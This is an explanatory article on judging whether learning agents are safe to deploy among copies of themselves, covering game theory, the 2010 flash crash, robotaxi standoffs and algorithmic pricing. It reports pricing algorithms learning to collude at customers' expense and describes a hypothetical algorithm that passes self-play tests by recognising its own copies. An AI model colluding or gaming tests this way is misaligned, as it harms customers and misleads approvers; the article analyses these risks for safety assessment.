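# Judging whether a learning agent is safe to deploy among copies of itself and other learners

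## Learning agents, games and the two meanings of self-play

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of computer programs that learn by trial and error while other agents act in the same environment, such as trading programs in an electronic market or self-driving cars on a shared road. Each program adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives, and those rewards depend partly on what the others do. If the others are learning too, the result depends on how the learning processes react to one another. An algorithm that earns good rewards against a passive opponent can earn terrible ones against a copy of itself. Anyone deciding whether to approve such an algorithm therefore needs to reason about how it will interact with copies of itself and other learners. Most of the concepts for doing so come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on several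 parties at once.

### Games, strategies and learning algorithms

In its simplest form, a game has a set of players, each with a set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) sorts games by how the payoff functions relate. In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to zero, so with two players, whatever one wins, the other loses. A general-sum game has no such restriction. The games that matter for safety are those in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide, because in them both players can lose at once.

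A strategy (a "policy" in reinforcement learning) is a rule that gives the probability of each action. When the same players meet repeatedly, a strategy can depend on what happened before. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated two-action games in which a strategy consists of five probabilities, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, is one such strategy.

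A learning algorithm is something else. It takes the current strategy and the experience so far, and produces the next strategy. Albrecht and colleagues write this as

$$\pi^{z+1} = L(D^z, \pi^z),$$

where $\pi^z$ stands for the strategies in use at stage $z$, $D^z$ for the data collected up to then, and $L$ for the algorithm. The system that Lee and colleagues built makes the separation visible. One neural network holds the update rule, and they freeze it before deployment. After every match it reads the agent's own record of play and alters a smaller network, which holds the strategy. Each run starts from a random strategy, so what the agent ends up playing depends on the rule and on whom it has met. An inspector who examined only today's strategy would be examining the wrong object.

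Four further terms describe how good or how stable an outcome is. A best response is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible while everyone else's strategy stays put. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by changing its own alone. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one, provided that players may randomise. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off; an equilibrium need not have this property. Finally, a player's maximin value is the highest average payoff that it can secure whatever the others do:

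$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} U_1(\pi_1,\pi_2),$$

where $U_1$ is player 1's average payoff. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, call it the security value.

### Three games

Most of the examples in this literature use one of three small games. The payoffs below come from the appendix of *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

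**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (0 against −1) or defects (−2 against −3). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off cooperating, at −1 each. Mutual defection also gives each player its maximin value, −2, so an agent can get the most it could guarantee itself and still end up with an outcome that is worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

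**Stag Hunt**

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 10, 10 | 1, 8 |
| Hare | 8, 1 | 5, 5 |

Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are equilibria. Both players prefer the first, so their interests don't really conflict, but each may doubt that the other will hunt stag. Hunting hare guarantees a payoff of 5, and hunting stag is the better bet only if the other hunter does the same with probability above two thirds.

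**Chicken**

| | Chicken out | Drive straight |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken out | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Drive straight | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Two drivers head towards each other, and each can drive straight or give way. In each of the two equilibria without randomisation, one drives straight and the other gives way, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields. There is also a randomised equilibrium in which each drives straight one time in a hundred, so they collide once in ten thousand encounters and average −0.01 each. The maximin value is −1, which a driver can secure by always giving way. Unlike mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a collision is not an equilibrium, because either driver would have gained 99 points by yielding.

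Games called "Chicken" can differ greatly in severity. Lee and colleagues use a version in which each driver gets 0 for a collision, 1 for yielding to a driver who goes straight, 3 when both swerve, and 4 for driving straight past a swerving opponent. The outcomes rank in the same order as in the table above, but at this version's randomised equilibrium the drivers collide in a quarter of encounters, because a collision scores only one point less than yielding. A good average score in the mild version is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in the severe one.

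### What changes when the opponent learns

The theory of reinforcement learning for a single agent is based on the Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action, and this dependence doesn't change over time. Under these assumptions, plus some conditions on the size of the learning steps, standard methods provably converge to an optimal strategy.

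Now put another agent into the environment. From the learner's side, the opponent's strategy is simply part of how the world responds. In the severe version of Chicken, driving straight against an opponent who chickens out with probability $q$ pays on average

$$q - 100(1-q) = 101q - 100.$$

At $q = 0.995$ that comes to about +0.5, and driving straight is the best response. At $q = 0.98$ it comes to −1.02, and chickening out is far better. The payoff table is the same in both cases, but a shift of 1.5 percentage points in the opponent's habits reverses the best response. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It is worse than ordinary drift because the opponent's habits change partly in reaction to the learner's earlier actions. The environment then depends on the whole history of the encounter, which the Markov model rules out.

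Treating other agents as part of the environment is correct while their strategies are frozen, but it fails when they learn (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). Single-agent convergence proofs also stop applying at that point. According to the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues, the known convergence results for several simultaneous learners cover only restricted settings. For one simple gradient method, average payoffs provably approach those of a Nash equilibrium, but only in games with two players and two actions each. The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that learning will fail. The same textbook reports an idealised analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes of agents that each learn the value of their own actions independently. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, such agents can behave chaotically and never settle, yet still average more than the equilibrium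 payoff.

The usual baseline in this research is the naive learner, which improves its own payoff step by step as if the opponent's strategy were fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write its update as

$$\theta^1_{i+1} = \theta^1_i + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1_i, \theta^2_i).$$

Here $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the numbers that define the two strategies, $V^1$ is the learner's expected payoff, and $\delta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1$ points in the direction that increases $V^1$ fastest, given the opponent's current strategy.

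In a single round of the three games the gradient is easy to work out by hand. Let $q$ be the probability that the opponent takes the milder action (cooperate, stag or chicken out), and ask how the learner's payoff changes as it becomes more likely to take that action itself:

| Game | Slope of the learner's payoff |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 6q − 4 |
| Chicken | 99 − 100q |

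In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's payoff falls as its probability of cooperating rises, whatever the opponent does, so two naive learners both learn to defect. Repeating the game makes tit-for-tat possible, which could in principle prevent this, but it usually doesn't. Foerster and colleagues ran the repeated game fifty times with exactly computed gradients, and the naive learners ended in mutual defection, with a payoff of about −2 per round.

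In the Stag Hunt, learners that start by choosing at random ($q = 0.5$) face a slope of −1 and drift towards hare, which makes hare even more attractive to their partners. Levi and colleagues plotted the paths of pairs of naive learners from many starting points and found that a relatively large region of starting points led to the inferior equilibrium.

In Chicken, by contrast, the slope at $q = 0.5$ is +49, so both learners rapidly become more cautious. With small steps they approach the point where each yields 99 percent of the time, and then any slight difference between them pushes one towards driving straight and the other towards yielding. Two naive learners are therefore fairly safe in the game with the worst possible crash. The collisions that worry Levi and colleagues come from more sophisticated algorithms that use opponent shaping, which means choosing one's own learning steps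 to steer what the other agent learns.

### Two meanings of self-play

The word "self-play" has two uses, and Albrecht and colleagues give each its own name. Policy self-play is a training method in which a developer improves a strategy by having it play against itself, and often against its earlier versions. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess and poker among the games in which this method produced strategies beyond human expertise. DeepMind's AlphaZero program played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training. It then lost only 0.4 percent of its games with the white pieces against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scaled the method to a large real-time strategy game.

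The other use, "algorithm self-play", means only that all the agents run the same learning algorithm. Their strategies may differ, and so may their roles, their experience and their rewards. This can happen inside a simulation, but it also happens after release, whenever two owners field the same product and the copies meet. DiGiovanni and Zell use the word "compatibility" for an algorithm's ability to do well in such meetings. (Cross-play is the term for encounters between agents that run different algorithms, or the same algorithm from separate training runs.)

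Self-play during training and self-play after release differ in who bears the losses. During training, one developer controls both sides, discards the games that went badly, and usually keeps a single finished strategy. After release, each copy continues to learn from its own owner's rewards, and a bad outcome is a real loss to two owners, neither of whom can reset the other's agent.

The record in Go and poker is weak evidence that learning agents cope well with their own copies, and the mathematics of two-player zero-sum games explains why. In such a game, the most that one player can secure equals the least to which the other can hold it, and every equilibrium yields this value. If training brings a strategy close to equilibrium, the strategy secures roughly that value against any opponent, including a copy of itself. Two copies also cannot both end up worse off, because one side's loss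 is the other's gain. When Lee and colleagues trained their update rule against itself, they credited both copies with the average of their two payoffs. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, that average is always zero, so those encounters contributed nothing to the training. Two copies can do better or worse as a pair only in general-sum games.

Each part of the zero-sum argument fails in Chicken. A player's payoff is 1, −1 or −0.01, depending on the equilibrium, so there is no single value for training to find. Worse, combining the players' strategies from different equilibria need not give another equilibrium, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game it always does. Driving straight is part of the equilibrium in which the other driver yields. If each copy has learned its part of the equilibrium that favours it, both drive straight and each receives −100.

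Giving both copies the same strategy does not solve the problem either. If each gives way with probability $p$, each receives $-100(1-p)^2$ on average, which is highest at $p = 1$, where both always give way and receive 0. But a copy that drives straight against one that always gives way receives 1. An algorithm that keeps learning from its own payoff will therefore abandon the shared strategy that is best for the pair, and what it does next depends on how it accounts for the other copy's learning. Training at Go never puts an agent in this position, because Go has no outcome in which both players lose.

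## Why an algorithm must survive meeting its own copy

Once an owner deploys a learning agent in a market or on a road, other people decide which agents it meets there. This is the basis for two arguments that an algorithm must do tolerably well against its own copy. Levi and colleagues argue from the possibility of an attacker, while the other argument assumes only that the product sells well.

### The argument from malice

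Levi and colleagues put their case in a single sentence. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Two agents that run algorithm A drive each other to a catastrophic outcome.
2. Outside a simulation, the owner of an agent that runs A has no control over which algorithms other people run.
3. Anyone who wants to harm that owner can therefore run A as well.
4. So any ill-disposed outsider can bring about the catastrophe, and an algorithm that outsiders can wreck at will is not safe to deploy.

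The attack takes very little knowledge. The attacker only needs to find out which product the victim uses and then buy or download it, whereas exploiting a learning agent normally requires studying how it responds or training an opponent against it.

The attack also hurts the attacker. In the severe version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 points in a collision, so an opponent who cares only about its own payoff would not attack. The argument holds only if the attacker gains from the victim's loss in a way that the payoff table leaves out. For example, a competitor might be willing to wreck an old car to get a rival's new service off the road.

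But an opponent who is willing to lose doesn't need a copy, because it can drive straight every time. A learner that adapts will give way and receive −1, its maximin value, which is only a nuisance. A learner that keeps going because it expects the other driver to eventually yield will crash, so a one-line script can do as much damage to it as a copy could. Copying is a distinct threat only to algorithms that can handle stubborn opponents but fail against other learners.

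A little notation makes the relation between self-play and sabotage clear. Let $U(A,B)$ be the average payoff to the owner of an agent that runs $A$ when the other agent runs $B$, and let $c$ be the lowest payoff that the approver will accept. Safety in self-play means

$$U(A,A) \ge c,$$

while safety against attackers means

$$U(A,B) \ge c \quad \text{for every } B.$$

Since $A$ is one of the possible opponents, an algorithm that fails in self-play is not safe against attackers either. But doing well against a copy is no evidence of how $A$ will do against any other opponent $B$. A self-play test can therefore quickly rule out an algorithm, but it is a poor way to certify that one is safe from sabotage.

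Levi and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky as evidence that people attack learning agents. The paper is about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users fed it abusive material, it began to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Tay was learning from the people it talked to, so this was a real failure of a learning agent among other agents, but those agents were humans rather than copies of Tay. Testing two copies of Tay on each other would probably not have revealed the problem. The episode supports the premise that outsiders will try to derail a learner in public, but it isn't evidence that they would do so by copying the learner.

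### The argument from adoption

Copying an agent takes no skill or ill will, and most copying will be ordinary commerce. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, point out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. They also expect systems that adapt while in use to have a competitive advantage. If both points hold, the most widely copied agents will tend to be learners, and each will meet copies of itself more often as it spreads.

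Chicken shows how this can mislead an approver. Suppose that an algorithm always ends up driving straight, that a share $s$ of the drivers it meets run the same algorithm, and that all the others give way. Its average payoff is

$$(1-s)\cdot 1 + s\cdot(-100) = 1 - 101s.$$

In a pilot with one copy per thousand drivers, the algorithm gains about 0.9 points per encounter and looks excellent. With the same code, the gain disappears at one copy per hundred drivers, and at one per ten the algorithm loses an average of about 9 points per encounter. The pilot accurately measured performance when copies were rare, but they stopped being rare once the algorithm succeeded commercially.

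Meetings between copies of an algorithm increase faster than its market share $s$. If drivers meet at random, both run the algorithm in a fraction $s^2$ of all encounters, so doubling the share quadruples these meetings. Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, reports that the robotaxi company Waymo provided 450,000 paid rides a week in early December 2025, up from 250,000 in April. If the fleet had grown in proportion and stayed on the same streets, meetings between two of its cars would have become roughly three times as frequent. Expansion to new places works against this increase, because cars spread over more streets meet less often. By August 2026, the company was deploying cars to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

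It is hard to say how often copies of the same driving system collide with each other. Zhou notes that US federal data list more than 1,400 crashes reported by Waymo between July 2021 and mid-November 2025, but do not separate crashes with human drivers from crashes with other autonomous vehicles, so an approver could not calculate the rate from those figures.

### When the requirement applies

Neither argument shows that good behaviour in self-play is always necessary. If a firm runs one instance of a secret algorithm, that instance might never meet a copy, although an agent that a rival builds from the same published method would count as one. In a two-player zero-sum game, two copies cannot both lose. Something outside the agents may also prevent the catastrophe, such as a dispatcher who tells one of two cars to reverse, or an exchange that halts trading. The approver then has to judge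 the algorithm together with the safeguard, and needs evidence that the safeguard will be there after release.

An algorithm must be able to survive meeting its own copy if other people can buy or copy it, both sides can lose at once, and no such safeguard exists. The adoption argument is enough to establish this, and it is the stronger of the two arguments because it doesn't depend on an opponent being willing to lose.

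The requirement isn't sufficient, even with honest opponents. Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment that makes the gap visible. They fine-tuned two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different driving conventions. One had learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. A second model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while two models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Both conventions are perfectly sound among drivers who share them, so a developer who tested each model only with its own copies could easily have missed the trouble. (The fine-tuning was over before the simulations began, so this was a clash of fixed habits, not of learning processes.)

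A less innocent example is an algorithm that passes the test by recognising its copies. It might open every encounter with a particular pattern of moves, give way if it sees the same pattern in return, and otherwise drive straight. Its copies would never collide with each other. If two companies sold such algorithms with different opening patterns, both products would pass in self-play but crash every time they met each other.

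### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented case of automated agents driving one another into a loss comes from finance. By the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indices were already down more than 4 percent on the day. They then fell a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the two responsible regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released their findings on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reproduces the executive summary.

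At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The likely first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade at great speed and rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts. They soon held about 3,300, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them.

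The selling program and the high-frequency traders now reinforced each other. The traders' buying and selling raised volume, and the program sold faster as volume rose. Every 1,000 contracts traded raised its sales target for the next minute by 90, whether or not the buyers meant to keep them. The price fell 3 percent in four minutes. Then the high-frequency traders began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent.

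At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard steps in when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders can submit, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts. After the pause, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The pause had broken the loop long enough for buyers to come back. It had not removed the agent that started the trouble, because the selling program carried on until about 2:51, well into the recovery.

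In the market for individual shares, pauses had the opposite effect. Many firms' trading systems had automatic stops that halted them one by one when prices moved too far. While staff worked out what was happening, a significant number of firms withdrew from the market altogether. There were then almost no buyers for some sell orders, and a few shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. An emergency stop can end a spiral if it halts all agents together, but it can leave the remaining agents in a worse position if it halts them separately. An approver who accepts an emergency stop in place of good behaviour in self-play should check whether it halts all the agents together.

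The selling program was not learning. It followed a fixed rule, and only its speed varied. Kirilenko and colleagues come closest to showing whether the high-frequency traders were learning. They had transaction records for every account in this market on May 6 and the three days before, and compared, second by second, how traders' holdings moved with the price. For high-frequency traders, the relationship during the crash was the same as on the previous days, but for a slower group of intermediaries it changed. Some firms may have been updating their models over weeks or months, but the fast traders as a group show no sign of having learned new behaviour in those few minutes, even though their usual behaviour was ruinous in those conditions.

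The flash crash wasn't strictly self-play either. The selling program and the high-frequency traders followed different rules, and the records do not show how similar the high-frequency programs were to one another. But a New York Times account quoted in *Flash Crash report released* describes the selling algorithm as widely used across markets. The bank Barclays Capital supplied it, and the client chose the settings. So in finance, one vendor's algorithm can already act for many owners with different interests.

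### Robotaxis in each other's way

On December 6, 2025, a video appeared of three self-driving taxis, all Waymos, stuck on a dead-end street in San Francisco. Waymo confirmed to Zhou that two of them, both empty, had touched at low speed while making a multi-point turn. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* reports that the third, coming from the other direction, seems to have stopped when it sensed them. Residents could not get out. Waymo staff manually drove the two cars that had touched back to the depot. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, blamed excessive caution. He told Zhou that each car acts independently to stay safe, which can lead to indecision or small bumps in tight spaces. That is nearly the reverse of the crash in Chicken, where neither driver yields, and the harm was limited to a blocked street and perhaps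 scratched paint.

Two weeks later, on December 20, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that a car in an unclear situation requests advice from a remote team and then typically proceeds. According to Waymo's explanation, quoted in Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Smith, a legal scholar, was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that staff might have had to free particular cars first so that others could move, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo suspended its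 service from Saturday evening until Sunday afternoon.

One car can ask for advice without causing harm, but when hundreds of cars follow the same rule under the same conditions, they all ask at once and exhaust the help that the rule relies on. A two-car test would not have shown this problem, because the number of copies was part of the cause.

In November 2026 a Tesla driver filmed 23 Waymos held up by a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. The van had apparently parked in the lane, and a double solid line kept the cars from passing (Herger, 2026, *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*). This is weaker evidence of trouble between copies, because each car would presumably have stopped behind the van even if no other Waymo had been there. The jam may have formed only because all 23 cars followed the same rule separately.

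The published accounts don't establish whether Waymo's cars were learning during any of these incidents, but the available evidence suggests they weren't. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* reports that the company called the dead-end standoff a learning opportunity, which suggests that the learning happens at headquarters. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their handling of closed freeway lanes and of junctions where people direct traffic. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the remedy was a software update. The fleet's behaviour therefore seems to change when the company changes it, though this doesn't rule out some adaptation on board.

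Standoffs between different makes look more like the game of Chicken. In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox facing one another. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, comments that companies trained these cars to deal with erratic human drivers, and that the cars now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) relays an account from the person who filmed the scene. On a narrow road with parked cars on both sides, the Waymo kept edging forward and the Cybercab repeatedly tried to reverse out of the way, but the deadlock continued. The following month, also in Austin, a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between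 two Waymos in Austin*). None of these reports indicates that the cars were learning from the encounter. Both incidents are cross-play, so testing Waymos only against other Waymos would not have covered them.

The field record contains no clear case of two copies of a learning algorithm reaching the worst outcome by learning from each other, which is the failure that worries Levi and colleagues. The evidence for this failure comes from theory and simulations. The incidents do show that agents of the same make meet in large numbers soon after release, and that they can get into trouble even when they follow fixed rules.

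### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among several AI systems by the agents' goals and by whether cooperation between them is desirable. Miscoordination is a failure between agents that have the same goal. Conflict, which they define broadly, is any Pareto-inefficient outcome in a game where the agents' interests are partly opposed. Collusion is cooperation where the public would prefer competition, as when pricing programs keep prices high. They classify the flash crash under two of their seven risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, rather than as one of these failures, because it was a chain of reactions and not the pursuit of a shared or contested goal.

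Two Waymos in a dead-end street have one operator, who pays for both if they collide, so their problem is miscoordination. A collision in Chicken between copies that serve different owners is conflict by the definition above, because each owner would like the other to give way. Hammond and colleagues treat two autonomous vehicles on one road as having approximately the same goal, because the harm from a collision far outweighs what a risky overtaking manoeuvre could gain. This approximation leaves out the danger for the agents that Levi and colleagues study, because in the severe version of Chicken two such agents crash while pursuing a single extra point.

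The fix depends on the kind of failure. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as capabilities grow. If two cars have the same goal and can talk, one announces what it will do and the other adjusts, since neither has a reason to lie or deviate. If two copies with different owners can talk before a game of Chicken, each has a reason to be the first to announce that it is driving straight.

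## Stating what counts as a catastrophe and how often it may happen

"No catastrophe" is too vague a requirement to check. Two engineers can disagree about whether an algorithm passed the same test because one judges it by the average loss per encounter and the other by wrecked cars per year. The approver has to name the outcomes to avoid, set a limit on how often they may happen, choose when the counting starts, and decide whose losses count.

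### Which outcomes to rule out

In a game, a catastrophe is a combination of the players' actions. Driving straight in Chicken is harmless if the other driver yields, so a ban on driving straight would be too broad. The approver should instead list the joint outcomes that must not happen. In the severe version of Chicken, the only such outcome is the collision.

What an approver can demand of an algorithm depends on whether an agent can prevent the outcome alone. A driver can rule out a collision by always giving way, and loses at most one point per encounter by doing so, so the approver can demand that an algorithm avoid collisions with anyone. No player can bring about mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, so the approver can demand it only for encounters with particular partners, such as copies.

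The payoff table may also leave out outcomes that belong on the list of bad outcomes. In Chicken, the pair does best when both yield, but on a real street, two cars that both yield can trap residents, as the Waymos in San Francisco did. An approver who copied the list from the table would miss this standoff.

### Each encounter, an average or the long run

Let $k_t$ be the probability that encounter number $t$ ends in a listed outcome, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest rate that the approver will tolerate. The limit can take three forms:

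| Limit | Condition | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Per encounter | $k_t \le \varepsilon$ for every $t$ | Many crashes in total, if there are many encounters |
| Average over $N$ encounters | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} k_t \le \varepsilon$ | A cluster of crashes between quiet periods |
| Long run | $\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} k_t \le \varepsilon$ | Any finite number of crashes |

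Copies of an agent react alike to the same conditions, so their crashes could realistically cluster. A fleet with 100 crashes every day has the same annual average as one with 36,500 crashes on a single day and none on the others, but the second could overwhelm every hospital in a city. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors acceptable in isolation can compound in networks of agents. A cap on crashes per day guards against clusters better than a lower annual average would.

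The long-run limit is the least strict. If two copies collide in their first 10,000 encounters and then yield to each other forever, their long-run crash rate is zero. This limit is useful for describing where learning settles, but it does not protect the people in those first 10,000 collisions.

Requiring a minimum average payoff is also a weak safeguard. In Chicken, the two drivers' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a collision, so if they collide in a fraction $k$ of encounters, their combined payoff averages $-200k$ per encounter. Suppose that the approver requires each driver to average at least −1, its maximin value. Two copies can meet this requirement and still collide in one encounter out of a hundred. If the requirement applies to only one driver, that driver can collide in nearly 2 percent of encounters, win a point in all the rest, and still average −1, while its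 opponent averages about −3.

The randomised equilibrium of Chicken, with its one collision in 10,000 encounters, does far better than that floor. Levi and colleagues count it among the desirable equilibria that their method can find, and it is desirable compared with certain collision. But a car that has 20 such encounters a day has 7,300 a year, and a 52 percent chance of at least one crash in that time. A fleet with a million encounters a day would have about 100 crashes a day. The approximate solution that Levi and colleagues computed is slightly worse, with an average payoff of −0.011 for each driver, which corresponds to about 110 crashes a day for the same fleet.

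These rates depend on the payoffs, not on what the public would accept. If a collision costs each driver $L$ points instead of 100 and the other payoffs stay the same, each drives straight with probability $1/L$ at the randomised equilibrium, and they collide with probability $1/L^2$. Levi and colleagues also use a "Baby Chicken" game with $L = 3$, which gives one collision in nine encounters. With a million encounters a day, $L$ would have to be about 19,000 to bring the rate down to one collision a year. The approver should therefore set the tolerable rate first and then check whether the equilibrium meets it.

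### Losses during learning

Crashes in simulation waste only computing time, but if an algorithm keeps learning after release, the approver also has to count the crashes that happen while it is still learning to behave well.

In the remedy that Levi and colleagues propose for Chicken, each copy tries out three objectives, one of which is its own payoff, and gradually favours those that have worked best. Each copy picks among them at random at first, so both copies pursue their own payoff in about one in nine initial pairings. With the shaping method that Levi and colleagues used, this combination leads to a collision. The copies later learn to avoid it. The early collisions do no lasting damage in the simulation, because it resets both agents after each episode, but collisions on a road would.

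An approver can cover the learning period by capping the expected total,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} k_t \le K,$$

where $t = 1$ is the first encounter after release and $K$ is the number of crashes that the approver will accept over the first $N$ encounters. An algorithm that learns quickly but recklessly can fail this test even if its final behaviour is flawless.

### When the agents do well and others pay

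In Chicken, the interests of pedestrians, who are not in the payoff table, roughly match the drivers' because nobody wants a collision. In a market, the players and the people outside the game can have opposite interests. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that two pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

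In the main simulation by Calvano and colleagues, two sellers with a cost of 1 per unit repeatedly set prices simultaneously. Each chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the Nash equilibrium price of a single round (about 1.47) to just above the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit (about 1.92). Both used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the value of each action in each situation and updates one entry after every trial. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The sellers began with random prices and experimented less over time. They could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude. The researchers treated learning as complete once neither strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

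They measured the result by the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller after learning, $\pi^N$ the profit at the one-round equilibrium, and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of settings for learning and experimentation, the average gain was between 70 and 90 percent. In the setting that they studied most closely, with 1,000 sessions, it was 85 percent. With three sellers it fell to 64 percent and with four to 56 percent.

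If both sellers in this model move from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price, each seller's profit per period rises from about 0.22 to 0.34. The demand formula implies that customers' surplus, the value they get from their purchases beyond what they pay, falls from about 0.72 to 0.33. Customers lose about 1.7 for every 1 that the sellers gain. Yet the sum of the two sellers' payoffs and the lower of the two both rise, so any welfare function (a rule that scores an outcome from the players' payoffs) that rewards higher payoffs for both would score the change as an improvement. The approver therefore has to set a separate limit on harm to customers.

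### How robust is price collusion?

Calvano and colleagues argued that the sellers had learned to punish each other for cutting prices. When they forced one seller to undercut for a single period, the other lowered its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. They also found high prices, on average 67 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, and the same reaction to a price cut. But a forced price increase set off the same reaction in 960 pairs, which is odd if the reaction is a punishment. They calculated that the best possible plan against each seller's frozen strategy would have raised profits by 17.5 percent on average. They argue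 that prices stayed high because neither seller had tried the profitable deviations. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the discrepancy to the earlier study's narrower check, which looked for improvements one step at a time. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan still raised profits by 10.4 percent.

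Customers pay the high prices whichever side of this dispute is right about the cause, so an approver who prohibited only "punishment strategies" might pass an algorithm that does the same harm without one. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports that simpler methods can produce high prices without punishment or learned threats. In the paper's setting, firms try random prices for a while and then set prices using a demand estimate that leaves out their competitors.

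The size of the effect depends on the set-up. With a fixed amount of training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 possible prices to 0.23 with 200. In their cross-play test, which stopped the sellers from learning and paired them with partners from other training runs, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so customers benefited from the failure to coordinate. But Calvano and colleagues had let re-paired sellers keep learning. The profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A product could therefore pass a test in which unfamiliar sellers are paired and none of them learn, then learn to keep prices high in the market.

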